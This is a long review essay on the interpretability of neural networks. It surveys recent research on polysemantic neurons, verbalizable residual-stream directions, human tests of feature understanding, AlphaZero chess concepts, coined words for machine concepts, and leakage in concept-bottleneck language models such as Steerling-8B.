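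A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from a model that sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. With a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces. This test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the writer has to know what the neuron responds to most. The researchers still found some neurons that they call genuinely polysemantic.

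### Looking at what a neuron adds

All of these labels are based on what makes a neuron active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looks instead at what a neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a text about the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix unrelated things, and the automatic description of when it is active does not mention John.

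Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact. A fact can therefore be distributed over many neurons while each neuron has a meaning.

"Adds the word John" is a real but limited interpretation of a neuron. It lets a user predict what happens if someone switches the neuron off, but the user has to look at other neurons to tell whether the model is representing a computer program or an evangelist. Practical results are also mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons chosen by their apparent meaning generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers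 trained on labelled examples.

### Objections to the case for neurons

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, repeats the measurement of weak activations on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each word or word piece rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. To account for one prediction of the largest model, a person would have to read about 286,000 labels, which would be impossible however good the labels were. This objection concerns the number of neurons and leaves open whether individual neurons mean anything. inneratom-ai has announced a test of the 90% figure but had not published it by the end of November 2026.

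The choice of texts can also make a description unreliable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts were used for the Goodfire results and proposes trying gibberish and newly invented patterns. A description written from ordinary text may fit only ordinary text, yet people often want to interpret a model because they fear what it will do in unusual situations.

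Patterns spread over many neurons can also lack a settled meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained an arrow that, when added to a language model's activations, pushed the model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it was applied. In the two-neuron example, by contrast, an arrow stood for the same thing at any length. Two other arrows each pushed the model towards a different task, but their sum pushed it towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt searched for arrows that behave like this, so the experiment shows that they exist, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on them. Still, a label for a direction should include the range of strengths at which it has been tested.

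Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a model. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total called the *residual stream*, which later layers use as input. In Llama 3.1 8B, this total has 4,096 numbers for each word, and more than 450,000 neurons contribute to it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She does not expect it among the neurons, because it would cause too much interference there. If this is right, a user can interpret neurons one at a time but still needs something like a dictionary to interpret the residual stream.

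### How much of the processing has words?

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, looks for meanings in the residual stream without training an autoencoder. For each word in the model's vocabulary, its method finds the direction that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Comparing the residual stream with these directions gives a list of words that the model has become more likely to produce.

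The list can contain reasoning steps that appear nowhere in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" is on the list. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. These directions pass the intervention test that a good interpretation needs to pass.

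The directions that the method can translate into words cover only a small part of what goes on in the model. About 25 of them are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The rest can still have meaning. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines all had about the same length, and it broke the new line in roughly the right place. No numbers appeared on the method's list of words, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, numbers appeared on the list, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. Line length has a clear meaning, and the model used it in both cases, but in the first case the model held it in a form that the method cannot translate into words.

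The share of variation is also a poor measure of importance. When the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that these directions capture and the rest, the captured part made up only 6–7% of the variation. Yet when they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

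The researchers cannot make sense of some of the lists, and they do not know whether these contain noise from the method, concepts with no single-word name, or content they fail to recognise. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly unreadable, and it is unclear whether this is due to the model or the method.

### No meaning, or none found yet?

Failure to find a meaning is weak evidence that there is none, because the search can go wrong in many ways. Researchers may have looked at one neuron when the meaning lay in a pair, or at what activates the "John" neuron instead of what it adds. They may also lack the concept needed to recognize the meaning. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical observer who sees a quantity rise both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Without the concept of entropy, this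 observer would take the quantity for a mixture of unrelated things.

Three kinds of evidence would more directly support the view that no meaning exists. One is that the model does not use the part. If changing a neuron never affects the output, the neuron represents nothing on the accounts of Shea and Harding. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed nearly meet this condition, but removing them raised the error slightly, and an activation that rarely affects the output may still have a large effect on a rare input.

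Another possibility is that the mixture is an accident of training. If neuron 12 combined curves with green only because of its network's random starting weights, then a network trained from different starting weights should combine different things. Paulo and Belrose's experiment cannot settle this, because they retrained only the autoencoder, not the model. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues compared different language models and found that features with several apparent meanings carry over even between models with different designs and training. They describe the mixtures as stable but not fully intelligible. Pure accident would not produce such agreement, so there is probably something in these mixtures for people to find.

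A part may have no description shorter than a list of the cases that activate it, and such a list can't be used to predict whether the next case will. To find out whether a neuron is like this, researchers have to write the description first and then test it on a different kind of text, as testingthewaters proposes.

By these standards, the evidence favours "none found yet" for most neurons in language models. Researchers can now describe neurons much like those they could say almost nothing about in 2023, and in the clearest cases, such as the "John" neuron, the meaning existed before anyone found it. The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress, because the models, the tools and the standard for success all changed. Some neurons remain unexplained even by the generous standard, and nobody has shown whether better tools would explain them.

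Many sparse autoencoder features have clear meanings, but there is no single correct set of features, since another training run or a different dictionary size produces a different set. A user can say that the model distinguishes Einstein from other scientists, which an experiment can confirm, but not that the model contains exactly one unit for Einstein.

Individual weights are the parts most likely to stand for nothing. None of this research gives a meaning to a single weight, which fits Facchini and Termine's view that parameters only serve to keep the error low, and Kieval's suggestion that some weights may be meaningless. But a group of weights can stand for something. The "John" neuron's outgoing weights together form the direction that makes "John" more likely.

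The search may slow down before anyone settles the remaining cases. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable components, citing the needs of present-day safety work. For an engineer who needs to know this week what neuron 12 stands for, the network is semantically opaque whether the meaning is missing or undiscovered. But the difference matters for what to try next. Better tools may help if there is a meaning to find; otherwise, the engineer has to interpret some other part of the network.

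## When a meaning exists but the user cannot grasp it

Suppose the engineer finds out what neuron 12 stands for and describes it correctly. Another user may still not understand the description, like the schoolteacher who could not read colour coordinates. The network remains semantically opaque to that user, even though the neuron's meaning is known.

### Three obstacles

The teacher cannot grasp the meaning because they lack training. Colour scientists have the knowledge, so a course would teach it. Translating the meaning into familiar words, such as "dark bluish green", would also help, though it would be somewhat less precise.

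The failures that Søgaard attributes to size come from limits of memory and attention, which are harder to remove. People can only work around these limits, using written notes, a computer, or a shorter description that groups many details under one name.

Sometimes people have no concept for what a part of the model tracks. Even if we count this as missing background knowledge, it needs a different remedy because everybody lacks the concept. There is no expert to ask, as with the doctors who could not classify their second group of patients. Somebody has to form the concept, probably from examples, before anyone can teach it.

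Researchers also need a way to check whether a user has understood. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether people can predict a "machine concept" on new examples. A machine concept is any property whose value depends on the model, such as whether it refuses to answer or whether a particular neuron fires. A user who grasps the concept should be able to tell which new inputs have the property, even if they cannot define it.

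### Passing a test without understanding

In an early comparison of image models, Bau and colleagues matched the units of four networks against a fixed set of labelled concepts and counted the matches. A unit that tracked something outside the set was not counted, even if a person could easily have understood it. Borowski and colleagues later showed people pictures that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues used this forced-choice task on 720 units from nine models.

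Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can do well on the task without understanding the neuron. If the weakly activating pictures show corn, and so does one of the two new pictures, a participant can rule that one out and pick the other. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with pictures from the middle of the neuron's range (ranked 25,000th out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about what it responds to. If ruling out a picture didn't help, participants should have scored 50% by chance. They scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 people).

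Raw scores can rank models in the wrong order because their baselines differ. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. The older results are still informative, since most of the margin above 50% remains for both models.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that give people no wrong picture to rule out. They studied six vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and process the patches together. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models, trained on pictures with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with text. All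 four are the same size as ViT-B.

The researchers extracted features from each model with a sparse autoencoder. For each of 559 pictures, they picked the three features that mattered most to the model's classification. For each feature, participants saw an artificial picture that activated it, nine real pictures that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where in those pictures it was active.

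In the pointing task, they clicked on the spot in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on how active the feature is at that spot compared with the rest of the picture, and a spot with average activity scores 50. Suppose the average is higher than the activity in 70% of the picture, and the click lands on a spot more active than 94% of it. The score is then

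50 + 50 × (94 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 90.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each description for *plausibility*, using a separate image-and-text model to measure how well it fitted the most active regions of the nine pictures. They also scored *agreement*, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

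| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement, but people still did much better than chance with every model. On plausibility, for instance, chance is about 0.19, and even SigLIP's 0.253 is three quarters of the way from chance to ViT-B's score.

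Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and the models' performance at classifying pictures, dividing a scene into labelled regions, or telling which patches belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to show that. The correlations for the first two tasks all lay between −0.48 and −0.77, so the study could have missed a real trade-off. It is safer to conclude only that better performance did not bring features that people understood better.

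Two other properties were associated with higher scores. The first was *locality*, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small area. Its correlation with pointing was 0.91, and DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher on pointing than DINOv2. The second was how well a model's broad groupings match human ones, such as whether it treats a buffalo as more similar to a spider than to grass.

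Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. The experiment cannot separate this from other explanations. Participants spent 10 to 13 minutes on the study and had only a short practice session, so a low score could mean that they needed more training, that they lacked the concept, or that the feature has no settled meaning. The locality result suggests that attention is part of the problem. When a feature is active across half the picture, the viewer has to guess what those regions have in common.

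### Confidence and agreement

Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence were small, but higher confidence went with worse results often enough that users' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a feature. Confidently misreading a feature is also more dangerous than recognizing that it makes no sense, because a user who recognizes this will look for another way to check the model.

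Agreement between independent descriptions is better evidence, but it shows only that the pictures suggested the same idea to the people describing them. Suppose the nine pictures show birds on branches and the feature responds to the branches. Nearly everyone could write "bird", and they would be wrong. A pointing task can expose this mistake, because people who click on the bird in a new picture will score badly. The task is less useful if everyone writes "red beak" and the feature responds to beaks of any colour.

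In this study the measures correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 across the six models, so shared mistakes of the first kind were probably too rare to distort the ranking. None of the measures tests a description against the model itself. Colin and colleagues acknowledge this and say there is no reliable way to do it for vision models yet.

Low agreement about a feature's label does not show that the feature has no meaning. Ten birdwatchers might all recognise a feature for the wing bars of finches, while ten other people label it "stripes", "feathers" or "something brown".

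### Rules that overload the learner

Nobody knows for certain the right description of features like these. Research on *ultra-strong machine learning* avoids this difficulty because the machine produces an explicit rule. The term comes from a 1988 classification by the AI researcher Donald Michie, described in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). A weak learner only gets better at prediction. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner does so in a form that measurably improves people's performance beyond what they could achieve by studying only the examples.

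A rule can be explicit and still be too much for people. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They describe two programs that learned to win at noughts and crosses. In plain words, one program's rule for winning in two moves is:

> Make a move after which your opponent cannot win at once and has no reply that stops you from winning on your next turn.

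To follow it, a player has to imagine every reply, and then the next move after each one. The other program started with an extra notion, a "pair", which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule is:

> Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.

Now the player only has to look at the board after each possible move. The idea of a pair makes the task small enough to fit in the memory the player already has.

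Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", meaning it is short enough to learn and easy enough to carry out. In their experiments, people given a rule inside the window did significantly better than people who learned unaided, and people given a rule outside it did significantly worse. A correct interpretation can therefore leave a user worse off than having none. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) conjectures that a rule does harm when learning it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage.

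Good wording does not guarantee that an explanation will succeed. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults in half. With four possible faults, a two-two split guarantees that one more test will find the fault, but a one-three split does not. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practised without explanations, 62 practised with explanations by language models, and 42 practised with short explanations by experts.

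Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates of earlier studies, but the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems with water pipes and ordered lists. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who performed best at the start, the experts' short explanations improved results on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with no explanation, while the machine-written ones made no difference. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the length and complexity of the machine-written texts, which the judges had not penalised. If the exploratory result is confirmed, a short explanation helps mainly people who already have some grasp of the task.

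### Chess concepts from a machine

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players do not have.

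AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the activations for the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those for continuations it rejected, z⁻. They then searched for a direction v that separates the two at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for all t ≤ T

Here T is the length of the continuation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small favours directions that involve few neurons. Each direction is a candidate for the idea behind a plan.

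Schut and colleagues kept only candidate directions that a weaker version of AlphaZero had not yet learned but could learn from examples. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently explain those directions better than patterns from human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

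| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three zeros and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still encouraging, but the published standard error probably overstates its certainty.

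The study also had no comparison group for the grandmasters, so some of their gain may have come from a general readiness to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They did run a comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than on positions that illustrated the concept.

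In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provoking Black to move a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Without it, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

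Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens. The combination seems new, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what unites the puzzles for this concept. The grandmaster had begun to use a concept that nobody could define, which is enough for playing better chess but not for stating in a report what the direction stands for.

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a failed lesson about giving up material to gain space. After the lesson, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in one puzzle because Black could try to keep the extra material. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they understood.

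### New words for machine concepts

Any description of a new concept in ordinary language makes it sound like an old one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) therefore proposes coining words for machine concepts. One example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages people to assume that the neuron tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them to check whether it does.

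One objection to coining new words is that a longer description in existing words would do. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may always be possible, but reply that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words, whereas people can form "houseboat" because they have the word "house". This reply is good for concepts that people could already describe at length, because the new word saves memory, as "pair" does in noughts and crosses. If nobody can describe a concept, a new word only gives people a way to refer to it, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

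Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, the model Gemma graded several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma gave the results an average grade of 3.8 when the researchers used the word to ask for extremely good answers, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The answers to the first request were effusive, so Gemma may give higher grades to effusive answers.

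In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly. They trained words for seven simple properties of an answer, such as brevity or flattery, and asked the model what each word meant. They checked each description by putting it in the request in place of the word. On average, the words moved the answers 92% of the way from the model's usual behaviour to that of the training examples. Full descriptions moved them 83% of the way, and the best single-word synonyms 39%.

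Some of the synonyms would be no use to a person. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, the model gave the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the request also worked on a different model, Gemini. But a person who looked up the new word and found "lack" would not guess that it meant brevity, so a description can pass a test on models and still not tell a user what the word means.

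The researchers chose these seven properties themselves, and they measured only how models behaved. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) extends the same technique to controlling models, which does not require anyone to understand the words. To test the original proposal, researchers would use examples to teach one group of people a word for an unfamiliar machine concept, show another group the same examples without the word, and see whether the first group better predicts the concept on new examples.

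### Was a teachable concept ever opaque?

A machine concept can be semantically opaque to a grandmaster even if the grandmaster can learn it from a few examples. Before the lesson, the grandmaster could not interpret the direction in AlphaZero's activations that represents the concept with the knowledge and time available, and that is enough for semantic opacity. The concept was not essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, because nothing in the grandmaster's nature made the knowledge impossible.

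Successful lessons also provide little evidence about machine concepts in general. The grandmasters saw only concepts selected for teachability, and few people are better able to learn new chess ideas. An average player might learn nothing from the same puzzles.

A failed lesson also does not prove that a concept is beyond human grasp. Schut and colleagues gave the players a fixed amount of time, and they suggest that the players might have learned more with longer study or a chance to try out moves against AlphaZero. A better candidate for permanent opacity would be a property whose shortest accurate description is too long for anyone to hold in mind, even with the help of new notions like "pair". A person with a computer could still work out which inputs have the property, but could not say in a usable form what those inputs have in common.

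## When a part's name does not mean what the user needs

Engineers can try to avoid having to work out what a model's parts mean and teach those meanings to users by building the model from concepts its users already have. Each important part of such a concept-based model has a familiar name from the start. But the name may describe the part wrongly, or describe it correctly without telling the user what they need to know.

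### The concept bottleneck

Many concept-based models follow a design called the *concept bottleneck*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Like the odd-or-even model with "number" and "colour", it has two stages. The concept stage scores the concepts, and the prediction stage computes the answer from those scores alone.

Suppose the factory that rented a closed pump monitor now builds its own this way, again with scores for "overheating", "leak" and "worn bearing". For one pump, the concept stage, a neural network, gives scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The prediction stage is a weighted sum with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 and a constant of −1.5:

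(2 × 0.9) + (1.5 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.2) − 1.5 = 0.65

A positive result means the operator should stop the pump. Overheating contributes by far the most, so the operator checks the temperature. If the pump is cool, the operator can set the overheating score to 0. The result then falls to −1.15, so the pump can keep running.

To train the monitor, the factory needs to know whether each pump in the sample broke down and which of the three faults an inspector found in it. A *concept loss* measures how far the scores are from the inspector's findings, and a *prediction loss* measures how far the answer is from what happened to the pump.

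### Leakage

When training reduces both losses together, the prediction loss also changes the concept stage. Suppose old pumps break down more often, and a pump's age affects its sensor readings but is not one of the three concepts. Training can then improve the predictions by making the overheating score depend on age as well:

| | New pump | Old pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Hot | 0.85 | 0.99 |

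Every hot pump scores above 0.5 and every cool pump scores below it, so an inspector with a thermometer finds no mistakes. But the prediction stage uses the exact score, and it assigns a higher risk to an old cool pump than to a new cool one. An operator who sees 0.30 will read it as a slight sign of overheating, but it mostly reflects the pump's age. Researchers call it *leakage* when a variable named after one concept also carries other information.

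*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) gives the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. The model can correctly calculate how much its output will change if someone lowers this variable. But a user who lowers it to remove sport from a text may also change how the text treats men and women, which the name does not indicate. Predicting how much an intervention will change the output is therefore a weaker test of an interpretation than predicting, in words, what will change.

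To fix this, Koh and colleagues trained the two stages separately. The prediction stage learns from the inspector's findings, which are all 0 or 1, so it cannot learn to infer a pump's age from the decimals. The prediction loss no longer affects the concept stage. As a result, the monitor does not use age, and its predictions get worse if age matters.

### A user with a fixed vocabulary

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general theory of when a model is interpretable to a given user. The user in its main example has a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word applies to an object, and limited time and computing capacity. This user might rate an apple 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", and multiply these to get 0.27 for "small and round".

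The theory has three premises for this user. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user (*shared meaning*). The model's predictions must depend only on those concepts, so that changing the background of a picture cannot change the prediction about the apple (*concept dependence*). The model must also combine the concepts in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions (*tractable combination*).

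Barbiero and colleagues state shared meaning formally in terms of changes to an object. Let u(z) be the user's score for a concept on an object z, let m(z) be the model's score, and let g be a change to the object. The model shares the user's meaning if

u(g(z)) > u(z) implies m(g(z)) > m(z).

If enlarging an apple raises its "size" for the user, it must also raise its "size" for the model. The amount of the increase does not matter, since people can measure size in any unit. When researchers cannot change the objects themselves, they can compare pairs from a dataset and count how many the model puts in the wrong order.

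Counting the pairs a model puts in the wrong order can reverse how models rank on an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose a user rates three apples 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90 for roundness. A model that gives 0.52, 0.50 and 0.90 is off by about 0.01 on average but reverses the first two apples. Another model gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which is the right order, though it is off by 0.44 on average. In a test on artificial data, Barbiero and colleagues found that the network with the smallest average error also had the most pairs in the wrong order.

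The formal condition is weaker than the phrase "shared meaning" suggests, because it restricts the model only where the user's score changes. The leaking pump monitor can satisfy it even though its "overheating" score depends on age, which makes the name misleading. If the inspector records only "hot" or "cool", every hot pump gets a higher overheating score than every cool one, as the condition requires. The monitor can also meet the other two premises, because its prediction stage uses only the three scores and adds them up in a simple way.

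An inspector who recorded temperatures would probably notice the leak, because some old pump would score higher than a slightly hotter new one. But concept labels are often yes-or-no answers, which leave room for extra information. Barbiero and colleagues take steps against leakage when they train their own language models, but the protection comes from the training method, not from the three premises.

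### Ranking pictures by redness

Labelling thousands of examples by hand is expensive, so researchers often use an existing model instead. For example, De Felice and colleagues used CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in a common space, to decide which concepts applied to each picture. A concept-based model trained on such labels learns the meanings that the concept words have in the labelling model.

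Barbiero and colleagues tested what "red" means in three such models. They took a picture of a handwritten digit and made a series of copies, each redder than the last. For CLIP, they measured how closely each copy matched the word "red". They showed the other two, Moondream2 and Qwen2, pairs of copies side by side and asked which was redder, taking the majority of three answers.

The three models gave different answers in most cases, and their answers differed substantially from the true order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the two pictures swapped sides. This is worse than using an unusual standard for redness, because no ranking of the pictures is consistent with such answers.

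The researchers then corrected Moondream2, which had made the most errors, without retraining it. They created a series of example pictures with increasing amounts of red and recorded how Moondream2's image encoder represented each one. They gave each test picture the rank of the example with the most similar representation, and the resulting order was perfect. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the encoder probably contained the information all along and that the errors arose when the model turned it into an answer.

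The repair is a promising way to give a part a meaning the user already has in mind, since the user only needs to sort examples rather than define anything. But redness was an easy case. If the copies also became brighter or darker as they became redder, a brightness scale would have produced the same perfect order. A harder test would mix pale reds, dark reds and bright oranges. The repair also doesn't change Moondream2's own answers, so it will still make the same mistakes when asked which picture is redder.

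### 33,732 names for a language model

Barbiero and colleagues call Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the largest concept-based model currently available. Madsen and colleagues describe the model, which they built at the company Guide Labs. They had to create their own list of concepts because no existing list was broad enough for a general language model.

A language model first tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases for their topic, purpose and tone. The team grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then learned to mark these concepts in new passages and labelled the whole training text.

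To find out whether people would recognise the concepts, the team collected the words that were unusually common in the passages for each one. The measure was

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word).

If "referee" makes up one word in 1,000 in passages about football and one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 50. Participants saw only these lists of words, for 100 concepts, and tried to name each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, participants then rated several names from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, names by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

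The machine-written names are therefore about as good as human ones for most of the concepts tested. But the participants compared each name with words from the training text, and the study did not use the trained model. To connect the names with the model, the team listed the words that each concept variable promotes most and had a language model rate how well they matched the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A "sports" variable that also encoded gender could still get full marks if the words it promoted most were "team", "coach" and "match".

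The labels also apply more loosely than their names suggest. On passages the labelling model had not seen, its labels averaged 2.94 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. The team counted a label as successful if it was rated 2 or higher, meaning the concept was at least minimally present. A high score for "state elections" may therefore mean only that a passage touches on them, while a user would probably assume they are its main topic.

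*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study that changes the scores of Steerling-8B's concepts, wrongly describes all 33,732 of them as medical. By Madsen and colleagues' count, only about 2,700 (8%) are. A doctor who relied on the study's description would expect far more medical detail than the vocabulary contains.

### How much of a prediction has a name?

Steerling-8B does not rely on named concepts alone. It also has about 101,000 unnamed ones, which it develops during training to represent what the names miss. At each position in a text, the model computes a hidden state h, a long list of numbers, and splits it into three parts:

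h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of the unnamed concepts, and ε is the residual. The model computes the score of each possible next word as a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so each score splits exactly into named, unnamed and residual shares.

This exactness guarantees very little. Since ε is by definition h − k − u, the three parts would add up to h even if the named concepts were nonsense. Madsen and colleagues warn that a residual can absorb most of the prediction and leave such a division "practically vacuous". They therefore train the model to keep the residual small, and they measure the concepts' share of the word scores. If the three contributions to a word's score are 3, 4 and −1, the share is

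(3 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 1) = 0.875,

which ignores the minus sign. Steerling-8B's average was 0.876. However, the measure combines named and unnamed concepts. Contributions of 0.5, 6.5 and −1 would also give 0.875, although hardly anything in that prediction has a name.

Without the residual, the share would be 100% by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it in a smaller model but decided to keep it because the model became noticeably less capable.

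They also took precautions against leakage. Early in training, the prediction stage received the correct concept labels instead of the model's own scores, as in Koh and colleagues' method. But the model eventually had to work without those labels, so the team gradually lowered the probability of using them to one half. From then on, the prediction loss could again push extra information into the named variables. The team's four interpretability measures test whether the model detects the right concepts, whether the named and unnamed parts overlap, how large the concepts' share is, and whether each variable promotes fitting words, but not whether a named variable contains additional information.

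Late in the main training run, Madsen and colleagues found another gap between concepts' names and their behaviour. They picked 72 concepts at random and tried to steer the model's text towards each one by adding the concept's direction to the hidden states. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept's presence in the text averaged 1.07, compared with 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. But the quality of the text was much lower, 0.97 compared with 1.59. Roughly a third of the concepts, generally the less frequent ones, stayed inactive however strongly they steered. They attribute both problems to the model not having been steered this way during training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage.

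### Do 500 concepts explain a prediction?

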